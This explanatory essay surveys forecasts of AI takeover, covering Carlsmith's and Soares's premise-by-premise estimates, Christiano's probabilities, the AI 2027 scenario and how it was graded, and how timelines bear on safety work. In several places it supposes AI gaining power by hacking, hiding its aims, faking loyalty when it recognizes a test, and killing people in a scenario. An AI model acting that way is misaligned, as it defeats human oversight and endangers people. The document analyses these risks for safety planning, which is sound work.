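The main problem with the objection is that a takeover doesn't depend on the average adopter. If a hospital takes ten years to buy an AI system, the medical benefits are delayed, but an AI could still misuse the systems of a company that bought one in a week. AI developers use their newest models before anyone else does. An AI could also hack into organizations that haven't adopted AI or redesigned their work around it.

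Slow institutions may also be slow to defend themselves. Christiano described a scenario in which AI goes from having fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. A government that needs years to adopt AI would probably struggle to write and enforce rules for it in that time. Karnofsky thought a world where AI is kept scarce might in many ways be more dangerous. A single system could then fill the available servers with its own copies and face little competition.

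Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence alone isn't power, and their argument is strong against forecasts that put superintelligence and takeover on the same day without explaining how one leads to the other. If they're also right about persuasion, an AI would find it much harder to gain power through people. Their argument is weakest if AI can gain enough power through hacking, or if the armed forces adopt AI quickly because they fear falling behind.

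### Why Ege Erdil expects full automation in 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose estimate for chess programs put r below 1, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he says he disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about the software-only singularity, an intelligence explosion that fits ten years of progress into about six months with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence and gives such an explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

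Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He expects AI to need much less data as research speeds up, so that it can learn quickly from all kinds of experience. If he's right, a shortage of data on tasks such as robots repairing machinery would hold AI back only briefly. Erdil's view is more plausible if learning such tasks takes a lot of real-world practice.

Most of the wait in Erdil's median forecast comes before superhuman software exists, so the median does not imply a 14-year lag between superhuman software and power. He gives only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, though he agrees with Kokotajlo that even this is high enough to need a serious plan. For 2027 he predicts AI that can control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If robots could already repair a power station by then, that would be good evidence that he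 overestimates how long physical work will resist automation.

### Evidence that would change the estimate

Many of the facts that determine the lag will be visible before anyone builds a superintelligence.

| Fact | Shorter lag | Longer lag |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty of defensive AI | It cooperates with the attacker | It blocks attacks and warns humans |
| Control of weapons and power plants | Networked software can operate them | Someone on site has to act |
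| Robot learning | Skills learned in simulation work in real factories | Each new job needs long physical trials |
| Robot production | Tens of millions of capable robots already exist | Manufacturers start expanding only after superintelligence |
| Dependence on AI | Companies and armies can't function without it | People have kept the skills to replace it |
| Ability to shut AI down | Rival companies and countries must first agree | A few officials can do it quickly and have practiced |

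Whether defensive AI is loyal probably matters most, because loyal systems could help against hacking, manipulation and stolen machines, while a shortage of robots slows only the plans that need them. Loyalty is also the hardest of these facts to check, because robots can be counted but an AI system that recognizes a test may pretend to be loyal.

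## Putting a probability on takeover by a given year

A date for takeover-capable AI supplies only the first of the three factors in the chance of takeover, before the chances that it tries and that it succeeds. Even that factor takes some care, because every stage on the way has to finish before the year ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full automation of AI research has a 30% chance of arriving at the end of 2027, a 20% chance at the end of 2028 and a 10% chance at the end of 2029. Suppose also that takeoff and the lag to real-world power have a 35% chance of taking a year or less between them, and a 60% chance of taking two years or less. The chance that takeover-capable AI exists by the end of 2029 is then

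(30% × 60%) + (20% × 35%) = 25%

There is a 25% chance that AI will be able to take over by the end of 2029. If it had a 40% chance of trying and a 70% chance of succeeding if it tried, the chance of takeover by then would be 25% × 40% × 70%, or 7%. Automated research has a 60% chance of arriving by the same date, so using it as a stand-in for the ability to take over would raise the first factor from 25% to 60%.

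The probability that an AI tries to seize power has to cover every capable system in the world, because even if one company's AI behaves perfectly, a rival's might try.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith (2021) wrote at Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that by 2070 there would be an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. The AI systems in his argument outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

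Each percentage in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
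| This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first two premises roughly cover whether capable AI exists, the next two whether it tries to take over, and the fifth whether it succeeds. The sixth is a judgment about how bad the result would be, so a forecast of takeover can leave it out. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument in much the same way, but adds a claim that some systems will know that they are AI and whether they are still in training.

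Carlsmith was least sure about the third premise. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But developers need only a system that behaves well in the situations it meets, and he thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. However, a system might hide its aims, or a company under pressure from competitors might use one it knew was risky.

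He gave the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina did, is still far from disempowering everybody. He also expected smaller accidents to give people some warning. But he thought that a world in which AI had already done that much damage would be in serious trouble.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his total to more than 10%, without publishing new percentages for the premises. Becoming certain about the first premise would have raised the total only to 7.9%, so he must have become more pessimistic about something else too. AI progress since 2021 makes his 65% for the first premise by 2070 look very low, but correcting it adds less than three percentage points to his original total unless other premises change as well. They probably should, because his third premise allowed for 50 years of progress on making AI safe, and someone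 who expects dangerous systems by 2030 can't allow for that.

Carlsmith didn't claim much precision. When he assigned optimistic and then pessimistic probabilities to every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

### Whether long chains push the answer down

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure was much too low. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) uses a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix.

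| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 35% | 95% |
| Dangerous ones disempower humans on a catastrophic scale | 20% | 95% |
| Product | About 5% | 77% |

Differences in timelines explain very little of this disagreement. Soares's first figure is 1.3 times Carlsmith's, his second is 2.7 times, and his third is nearly five times.

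Soares also objected to the method by citing what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Few people like to call any premise nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the product of their probabilities. Someone who gives every premise 50% gets 12.5% from three premises and 1.6% from six, for the same event.

A second problem is that people find it hard to imagine the earlier premises having come true. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the pessimists are basically right. If they are, each of five premises has a 95% chance of being true, and if not, each has a 50% chance. Each premise then has a 59% chance on average, and multiplying the five averages gives 7%. The correct probability that all five are true is 18%, because the premises tend to come true together. Once the first four have happened, the pessimists are probably right, and the chance of the fifth is 84%.

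Carlsmith had raised both of these worries, along with a third, that the catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He thought this justified adding a percentage point or two, and told Soares that he didn't think such cases made up anywhere near half of the risk.

He replied to the main objection that some claims really require many things to happen. Nobody should give a high probability to a person winning the lottery and, shortly afterwards, being struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Stating such a claim as one premise would hide how unlikely it is. Forecasters of wars and elections often break questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

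Carlsmith also got about 5% from both the six-premise and three-premise versions. This is only weak evidence that the longer chain did not distort the estimate, because he tried to make the two versions consistent.

Soares suggested that forecasters should also write human survival as a chain. If survival required three things and each had a 70% chance, humanity would have a 34% chance of surviving. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive even if not all three happened. The objection is fair, but he had acknowledged the same problem in his own argument, since a catastrophe might happen even if not all six of its premises were true.

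The bias seems real, and a forecaster can reduce it by also estimating the total probability directly and asking why the two answers differ. But it can't fully explain the gap between 5% and 77%, because both men assigned probabilities to the same three premises. They also disagreed about the facts. Soares expected AI to go quickly from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful, so he thought a trillion-dollar disaster that people could learn from was unlikely.

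### Christiano's numbers

Christiano doesn't multiply premises. He gives overall judgments, and in autumn 2026 he gave several that are easy to mix up.

| Date, 2026 | Event | Period | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% | All things considered |
| September | The same | Three years | 15% | All things considered |
| 9 November | Takeover | None given | "Something like a coin flip" | AI developed in the quickest and easiest way |
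| 16 November | Takeover | One year | More like 10% than 1% | None stated |
| 16 November | Takeover | One year | Significantly more than 10% | Full speed, with no precautions that slow developers much |
| 16 November | Superintelligence | One year | About a third | No slowing down |

The September figures come from his personal statement on joining OpenAI's board, and they fit together. A steady 4% a year would add up to 11.5% over three years:

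1 − 0.96³ = 11.5%

To reach 15%, the risk in the second and third years has to average about 6% a year, if no takeover has happened before then. This agrees with Christiano's remark in the first lecture that much of the risk lies beyond the next year.

Only one of the November figures, "more like 10% than 1%", is directly comparable with September's 4%, because both cover one year. In Patel's transcript, Christiano immediately added that the risk would be significantly higher at full speed, so the figure he had just given presumably allows for some slowing down.

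He may have more than doubled his estimate in two months or hardly changed it, depending on how closeness is measured. For example, 4% is closer to 1% than to 10% by subtraction, but closer to 10% by ratio, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%.

The rise in his probability of sustained acceleration, from 50% to about two thirds, explains little by itself. If takeover within a year requires that acceleration, and nothing else changed, 4% would become only 5.3%. He may well have had other reasons to worry. Infobae reports that he cited a Center for AI Safety test built from freelance jobs of about ten hours each. AI systems completed about 40% of the jobs acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier.

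Christiano's coin-flip estimate changed the most as others repeated it. Like Wells, EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) added a three-year date that Christiano hadn't given. It also applied the figure to a world where AI labs "fail to take proactive steps". Christiano's own condition was much stricter, since a company could take no proactive steps and still develop AI fairly slowly because of a chip shortage or a new law. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the transcript, also loosened the condition, to a world without "significant additional precautions".

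A reader who compared EconoTimes' 50% with September's 15% would conclude that Christiano's three-year estimate had more than tripled in two months. Most or all of that gap could come from the different conditions and the missing date. For the three-year horizon he said only "high risk", though he added that the risk remained exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

The last two rows of the table can be combined because both assume that developers don't slow down. If "significantly more than 10%" means 15% to 25%, and takeover within a year requires superintelligence, then superintelligence takes over within the year in 45% to 75% of the cases where somebody builds it. Patel's summary describes this superintelligence as powerful enough to overthrow the government, but that doesn't mean it would try.

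He also implied an estimate, without giving a number, when he told the audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. If someone has probability p of dying in an AI accident, their probability of dying from cancer is about (1 − p) ÷ 4, which is smaller than p only if p exceeds 20%. So he seems to put the lifetime risk of dying from AI at 20% or more for most of the people in the room. This is compatible with a 15% chance of losing control within three years, since most of the audience will live for decades.

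### What other forecasts ask

Kokotajlo puts the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%, while Erdil puts it at about 20%. This probability is only the first factor in a takeover forecast. If they agreed on all the other factors, Kokotajlo's estimate of the probability of takeover would be roughly two and a half times Erdil's.

Another important disagreement in Patel's discussion with them was about how well much more powerful AI systems would treat people, and whether it matters that current ones are mostly quite nice. The answers affect the chance that AI tries to take over. Kokotajlo said that humans would probably lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially, but he rejected Patel's suggestion that he expected everyone to be dead by then.

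Kokotajlo's forecast of lost control assumes the fastest path, so it is most comparable to Christiano's even-odds estimate. Christiano's 4% and 15% estimates allow for the slowdowns that Kokotajlo's condition rules out.

Many other forecasts cover only the arrival of general AI. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks there is only a 25% chance that AI actually does half of those jobs within three years of reaching that level. Neither estimate includes an attempt to seize power.

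In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AI that outperforms top-10% professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050. Together these give about a 40% chance by 2050, so an expert who gave both answers would put the date when such AI becomes more likely than not after 2050. Quoting only "2050" leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

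Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make predictions, were for much earlier dates in late July 2026. The median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which has to pass a short list of tests, and October 2032 for a stricter version, which must also do things like assemble a complicated model car with a robot. Both medians predate the mathematics burst in October and METR's report on Anthropic in November, so they may have changed since.

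A late date for general AI doesn't make the eventual risk small. Someone who combined the institute's 40% by 2050 with the invented 40% chance of trying and 70% chance of success would get an 11% chance of takeover by about 2050, ignoring the lag. That is more than the 7% by 2029 in the first example, so the two forecasters would mainly disagree about how soon to worry.

AI Impacts asked about disaster directly in 2023, in the same survey of AI researchers that produced dates 69 years apart for tasks and jobs. Some respondents estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and their median was 5%. Others estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The order of magnitude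 may still be informative, but the survey isn't precise enough to separate 5% from 10%.

Extinction is also a different event from takeover, since AI systems could take over and leave humans alive. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, citing Business Insider, reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everybody within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton called 10% not unreasonable, while the AI researcher Gary Marcus saw no credible way for humanity to go extinct in the near term. Someone who agrees with Hubinger should give takeover a higher probability than extinction, unless they think AI would kill everybody by accident or at some person's request.

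In interviews during August and September 2025, 20 of 25 leading researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about when it might happen, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at AI companies. The interviews show that the worry is common among people who build the technology, but the answers can't be converted into a probability, because a researcher could call a 2% risk severe and urgent.

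### The objection that nobody knows

In September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor objected that probabilities of AI catastrophe are not based on special knowledge or a model. A life insurer can count past deaths, and an engineer can calculate the load at which a bridge will fail, but forecasters of AI takeover have no past cases to count and no tested theory of when takeovers happen.

Christiano agrees that he has no model. In his first lecture, he added that there is also no set of similar past events, so any number expresses "someone's subjective opinion". He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what follows from that.

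The objection is strong against anyone who treats these numbers as measurements. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% is so wide that it would be hard to base a decision on its midpoint. He also worried that most of his friends and colleagues were already concerned about AI, which could bias his judgment in ways he couldn't correct. Christiano has also worked among such people for years. Infobae reports a cruder worry from Gizmodo, that some safety organizations raise money and benefit from urgency, though Gizmodo thought it would be cynical to consider only that.

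The best reply is that people have to act on some view of the risk even if they refuse to state it. A government that leaves AI development unrestricted is acting as if the risk is low, or as if restrictions would make things worse. If lacking a model rules out saying 15%, it also rules out saying that the chance is negligible.

Giving numbers also lets people see where they disagree. "High risk" could mean 15% to one person and 60% to another, and they might argue at length without noticing the difference. Christiano gave figures in September, so a reader can check that they are consistent over three years and that a later headline changed their condition. Soares and Carlsmith each put percentages on the same premises, which lets their readers see that timelines were a small part of the dispute.

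This reply justifies stating the numbers but doesn't make them accurate. The record of past AI forecasts is evidence about how far to trust these numbers, though nobody can score a forecast of takeover in time to use the result. Disagreement between forecasters matters little for a policy that is sensible at both 3% and 30%, but these estimates can't justify a policy that is sensible at 10% and not at 4%.

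Christiano may also know things the public doesn't, since he sits on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. But he speaks only for himself, and according to Infobae he complained that the companies hold the most important information. Outsiders can't tell how much of his estimate comes from private evidence.

### A calculation with adjustable inputs

The first example on this page of arithmetic gave a 7% chance of takeover by the end of 2029, on the assumption that nobody slowed AI development. Adding a chance of slowdown turns it into a rough all-things-considered forecast:

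P(takeover by end of 2029) = E × (1 − S) × A × W

E is the chance that takeover-capable AI exists by the given year if nobody deliberately slows development. S is the chance that a slowdown keeps it from existing by that year. A is the chance that such AI attempts a takeover, and W is the chance that the attempt succeeds. All the values in the first row are invented, and readers can replace any of them.

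| Change | E | S | A | W | Takeover by end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 25% | 30% | 40% | 70% | 5% |
| Capable AI comes later | 10% | 30% | 40% | 70% | 2% |
| Capable AI comes sooner | 55% | 30% | 40% | 70% | 11% |
| No chance of a slowdown | 25% | 0% | 40% | 70% | 7% |
| A slowdown is likely | 25% | 60% | 40% | 70% | 3% |
| AI is less likely to try | 25% | 30% | 26% | 70% | 3% |
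| AI is almost certain to try | 25% | 30% | 95% | 70% | 12% |
| Defenders are strong | 25% | 30% | 40% | 55% | 4% |
| Defenders are weak | 25% | 30% | 40% | 95% | 7% |
| All the lowest-risk values | 10% | 60% | 26% | 55% | 0.6% |
| All the highest-risk values | 55% | 0% | 95% | 95% | 50% |

Someone who agreed with Kokotajlo and thought superhuman AI could seize power almost at once might choose roughly 55% for E. The 26% for A is the product of Carlsmith's probabilities for his third and fourth premises, and the 95% is close to Soares's view. W never falls below 50%, because takeover-capable AI is defined as AI that would probably succeed. Carlsmith's 40% for his fifth premise doesn't belong in the W column, because it covers weaker systems that do a lot of damage but might still lose.

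The inputs also affect one another. A slowdown gives researchers more time to make AI safe, which should lower A for any system that appears afterward. A slowdown that only delays capable AI until 2031 lowers the chance of takeover by 2029 but may not much change the chance by 2035. A very fast takeoff makes all four inputs worse, so their highest-risk values are more likely to occur together than if the inputs were independent.

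A reader who isn't sure which row to believe should average the results, not the inputs. For example, putting 25% weight on the bottom row and 75% on the starting values gives a 16% chance of takeover by the end of 2029, more than three times the 5% from the starting values alone.

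## Scoring past forecasts and revising

A takeover forecast implies smaller predictions that people can check long before anyone could know whether AI will take over. For example, a forecaster who expects fully automated AI research in 2028 should also have views about benchmark scores, company revenue and programmers' productivity in 2026. If those views prove right, the forecaster deserves some trust, but not a great deal, because the hardest steps come last.

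### What AI 2027 predicted

AI 2027 is unusually easy to check because it is full of dates and numbers. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI speeds up progress in AI software by 50%. By early 2027, it has almost automated coding, and China steals the model's weights (the files that contain the trained AI). During 2027, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence. In the ending that the AI Futures Project considered more likely, the US and China keep racing, robots build more robots in 2028, and misaligned AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon in 2030. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and makes its AI safe.

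In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explained how literally to take the story. He said the team tried to get the most important points right and filled in details that they knew were unlikely. They gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs have in the story. They also couldn't just choose the most likely event for each month, because a story written that way would never include an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month, even though it has a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years.

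The year in the title of *AI 2027* was Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing in early 2024. By publication his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 because changing it would have meant a lot of rewriting, and they all still thought it was one of the most likely years. It was roughly their mode, the single most likely year, which can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that the Guardian and other newspapers compared this old mode with a new median, which made the change in the team's forecasts look bigger than it was.

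### How the authors graded it

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each numerical prediction a pace. A pace of 100% means progress was as fast as AI 2027 predicted, and 50% means it was half as fast. Averaging across categories gave 58% to 66%, which they summarized as about 65%.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
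| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The best SWE-bench score rose from 72%, but only by about a fifth as much as the authors had predicted. They also thought, though they were very unsure, that no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025.

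The most important miss was how much AI speeds up research on AI software, because the rest of the story depends on an intelligence explosion, which can't begin unless AI makes that research much faster. At the end of 2025, the forecasters estimated that the speedup was about what they had originally thought it was at the start of the story. Meeting a revenue target is weaker evidence for the story, since a company can do that by selling a good product.

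The 65% depends on several choices. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors rejected this because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. For time horizons, they found that progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of their old model, but only 66% as fast as in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

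In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. Some of the increase may come from dropping the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the one about SWE-bench. The project's biggest error was now its prediction about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey it used. That error probably shouldn't affect the dates, because low public attention doesn't slow AI progress.

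AI 2027's predictions for mid-2026 were also less accurate than those for early 2026. China had apparently not merged its companies' AI projects, and the authors doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached the level of security that OpenBrain has in the story. The prediction for the gap between the best American and Chinese models was close. The story put it at six months, and it was about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

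### Turning the pace into a date

If reality keeps moving at the same fraction of the story's speed, then

expected date = April 2025 + (date in the story − April 2025) ÷ pace

In the story, takeoff lasts from the beginning to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which agrees with the authors' range of late 2027 to mid-2029.

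| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Beginning of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 75% | Summer 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 65% | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 60% | Early 2028 | Late 2029 |

The February choice between averages matters because a pace of 58% puts the start of takeoff in spring 2028, while a pace of 84% puts it almost a year earlier.

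The method also assumes a constant pace. In February the authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and allowing for this moved their forecast of takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But the pace can also pick up. In the story, AI makes software progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's November report implied that AI had made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If software provides 63% of that progress, as in Thomas Kwa's model, software progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. So if METR is right, actual progress had caught up by autumn with the prediction that worried the authors most in February, at least at one company.

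### Gradings by other people

People may grade their own forecasts generously, and in this case they also had to estimate the research speedup themselves. Grading by outsiders avoids the first problem but is less thorough.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that all the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late. The end of August was only five months after publication, so five months of predicted progress took six. That is 83% of the predicted pace, which would delay the start of takeoff by more than four months if it continued. According to the post, these were the easiest predictions to check.

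*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* tracked 53 predictions and found that the risks were arriving before the capabilities. If that pattern is real, averaging the pace across all the predictions could make the dangerous parts of the scenario look further away than they are.

*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* also scored claims from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays that predicted AGI by 2027. It rated three claims on track and one wrong, and left four open or pending. The wrong claim was that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, since Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. The open or pending claims included the AGI prediction, the intelligence explosion and superintelligence, so the scorecard doesn't yet show whether the essays' main argument is right.

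### Four revisions in a year

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts repeatedly since publishing AI 2027. The rows in the table cover different milestones, so only the direction of each change and the reason for it can be compared between rows.

| Revision | What changed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Model's date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031 | A corrected model, in which early AI helps research less |
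| April 2026 | Automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Dates moved slightly earlier | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher became likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

About two of the five years added by the December revision came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had left out that software improvements get harder to find, and it had a bug that exaggerated the early speedup. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff, the need for chips to run experiments, and new estimates of various inputs each added about a year. The AI Futures Project said that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had. The old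 model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland had suspected the model was missing something, and his own forecast was 2030, which he later thought looked better.

New data played a larger part in the April revisions. Kokotajlo (2026) reported that, because of METR's improved task suite and newly tested models, he had cut his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. In August, Kokotajlo set his forecast for the automated coder one month earlier than the model's, because AI 2027's pace suggested an earlier date.

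Forecasters who follow the evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next. If they expect to shorten their timelines in three months, they should shorten them now. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. Five moves in the same direction suggest that he was reacting too little to each piece of news. By November, his median had moved back to 2035. In December 2025, Kokotajlo left his median unchanged while writing that he had private information and expected to shorten his timelines within a few months. He did shorten them, so the December median was probably later than he believed.

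A careful forecaster's median can move by two years within a few months, so nobody should plan around the exact date. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, and by April 2026 it had moved about a year and a half earlier.

### What the fastest-path condition changes

Since August, the forecasters have assumed the fastest path in all their forecasts. Some of them were already doing so, although their documents implied that they had allowed for slowdowns.

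Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives an automated coder a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2028 if nobody slows down. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays it past that date, the overall chance is only 35%, and the median is later than mid-2028. Dropping the allowance for slowdowns would make the median earlier even if the forecaster had learned nothing about AI. The slightly shorter timelines in August could therefore come partly from the new condition that nobody slows down. The April revision is easier to interpret because Kokotajlo listed the input changes that produced it.

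A forecast that assumes no slowdown is harder to score. If a company pauses training for two months and the automated coder arrives a year late, the forecaster can blame the pause for the whole delay. To prevent this, forecasters should decide beforehand what counts as a slowdown and how much delay it could explain.

### Forecasters who expected too little

The best-known error in the other direction comes from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters in the tournament, who had excellent records of forecasting subjects like politics and economics, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

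A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The superforecasters gave this event a 2.3% chance and it happened, so they scored 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One miss doesn't prove that they were poor forecasters, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. Several misses in the same direction would be stronger evidence. The Institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress.

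People who expected fast progress have underestimated it too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

| Question, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard math problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
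| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey's respondents predicted most benchmarks well but did much worse on hacking and revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but even tripling the correct figure would have produced only $19.2 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

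In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relationship with people's estimates of AI risk. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people with longer timelines. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

This makes sense if the disagreement is mostly about what benchmarks mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil could give the same forecast for every benchmark next year and still disagree by many years about when AI will automate most work. Accurate benchmark forecasts wouldn't show which of them is right about takeover either.

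### Observations that should move a forecast

How far an observation should move someone depends on how strongly their theories disagreed about it:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if theory A is true ÷ its chance if theory B is true)

Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research expected this to be clearly false by mid-2027. If it is, someone who gave the prediction a 6% chance learns very little, while someone who gave it a 60% chance should change their mind a lot.

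The following observations would matter more.

- A controlled study of coding uplift in August 2027. If uplift was 2x in August 2026, Kokotajlo's inputs imply about 6x a year later. A result of 3x would mean that the gain had doubled only once in a year. Continuing at that rate would move the automated coder from spring 2028 to late 2030. A result of 12x would move it to late 2027.
- Revenue growth. Kokotajlo said that fourfold growth or more in 2026 would shorten his timelines and twofold or less would lengthen them. In the revenue method, being ahead of the expected level by a factor of two brings the automated coder forward by four or five months. AI 2027 had the leading company at $55 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic had already passed $65 billion.
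- Time horizons that double faster and faster. In December 2025, replacing this assumption with steady doubling moved Kokotajlo's model from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if each doubling took about four months. Clear evidence of a bend would therefore matter more than any single record.
- Success on ordinary work inside AI companies. Redwood Research expected that by early 2027, AI would usually succeed alone at tasks that take a skilled engineer there a full day. If it manages only half-day tasks, progress is one doubling behind, or about four months. If it manages only two-hour tasks, the delay is about eight months.
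- No superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, despite no slowdown. Someone who was evenly split between a model that gave this milestone an 80% chance by then and one that gave it 20% should now put 80% on the slower model.

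## Using the forecasts to choose safety work

If a safety researcher agrees with Kokotajlo that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, they have time for one or two projects before it happens. If they share Erdil's median of 2040, they could start with a doctorate. The best choice also depends on takeoff speed, which determines how much people can still learn and fix once AI systems become dangerous.

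In the table, a short timeline means AI research is fully automated before 2030, and a long one means this happens around 2040. In a fast takeoff, superintelligence follows within a year of full automation, and in a slow one it takes five years or more.

| | Short timeline, fast takeoff | Short timeline, slow takeoff | Long timeline, fast takeoff | Long timeline, slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
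| Warning signs | Few beyond those of 2026 | Many, starting soon | Years of mild ones, then very few | Many, over nearly two decades |
| Time to correct mistakes | Months | Several years | Years to prepare, then months | More than a decade |
| Competing developers | Mostly today's leaders | Today's leaders and whoever catches up | Possibly companies that don't exist yet | Many, in many countries |
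| Lead of the first developer | Short, but possibly decisive | Shrinks as others copy it | Possibly decisive | Small, unless it keeps its secrets |
| Government capacity | Existing laws and staff | New laws, little experience | Prepared agencies, if interest lasts | Laws that improve after failures |

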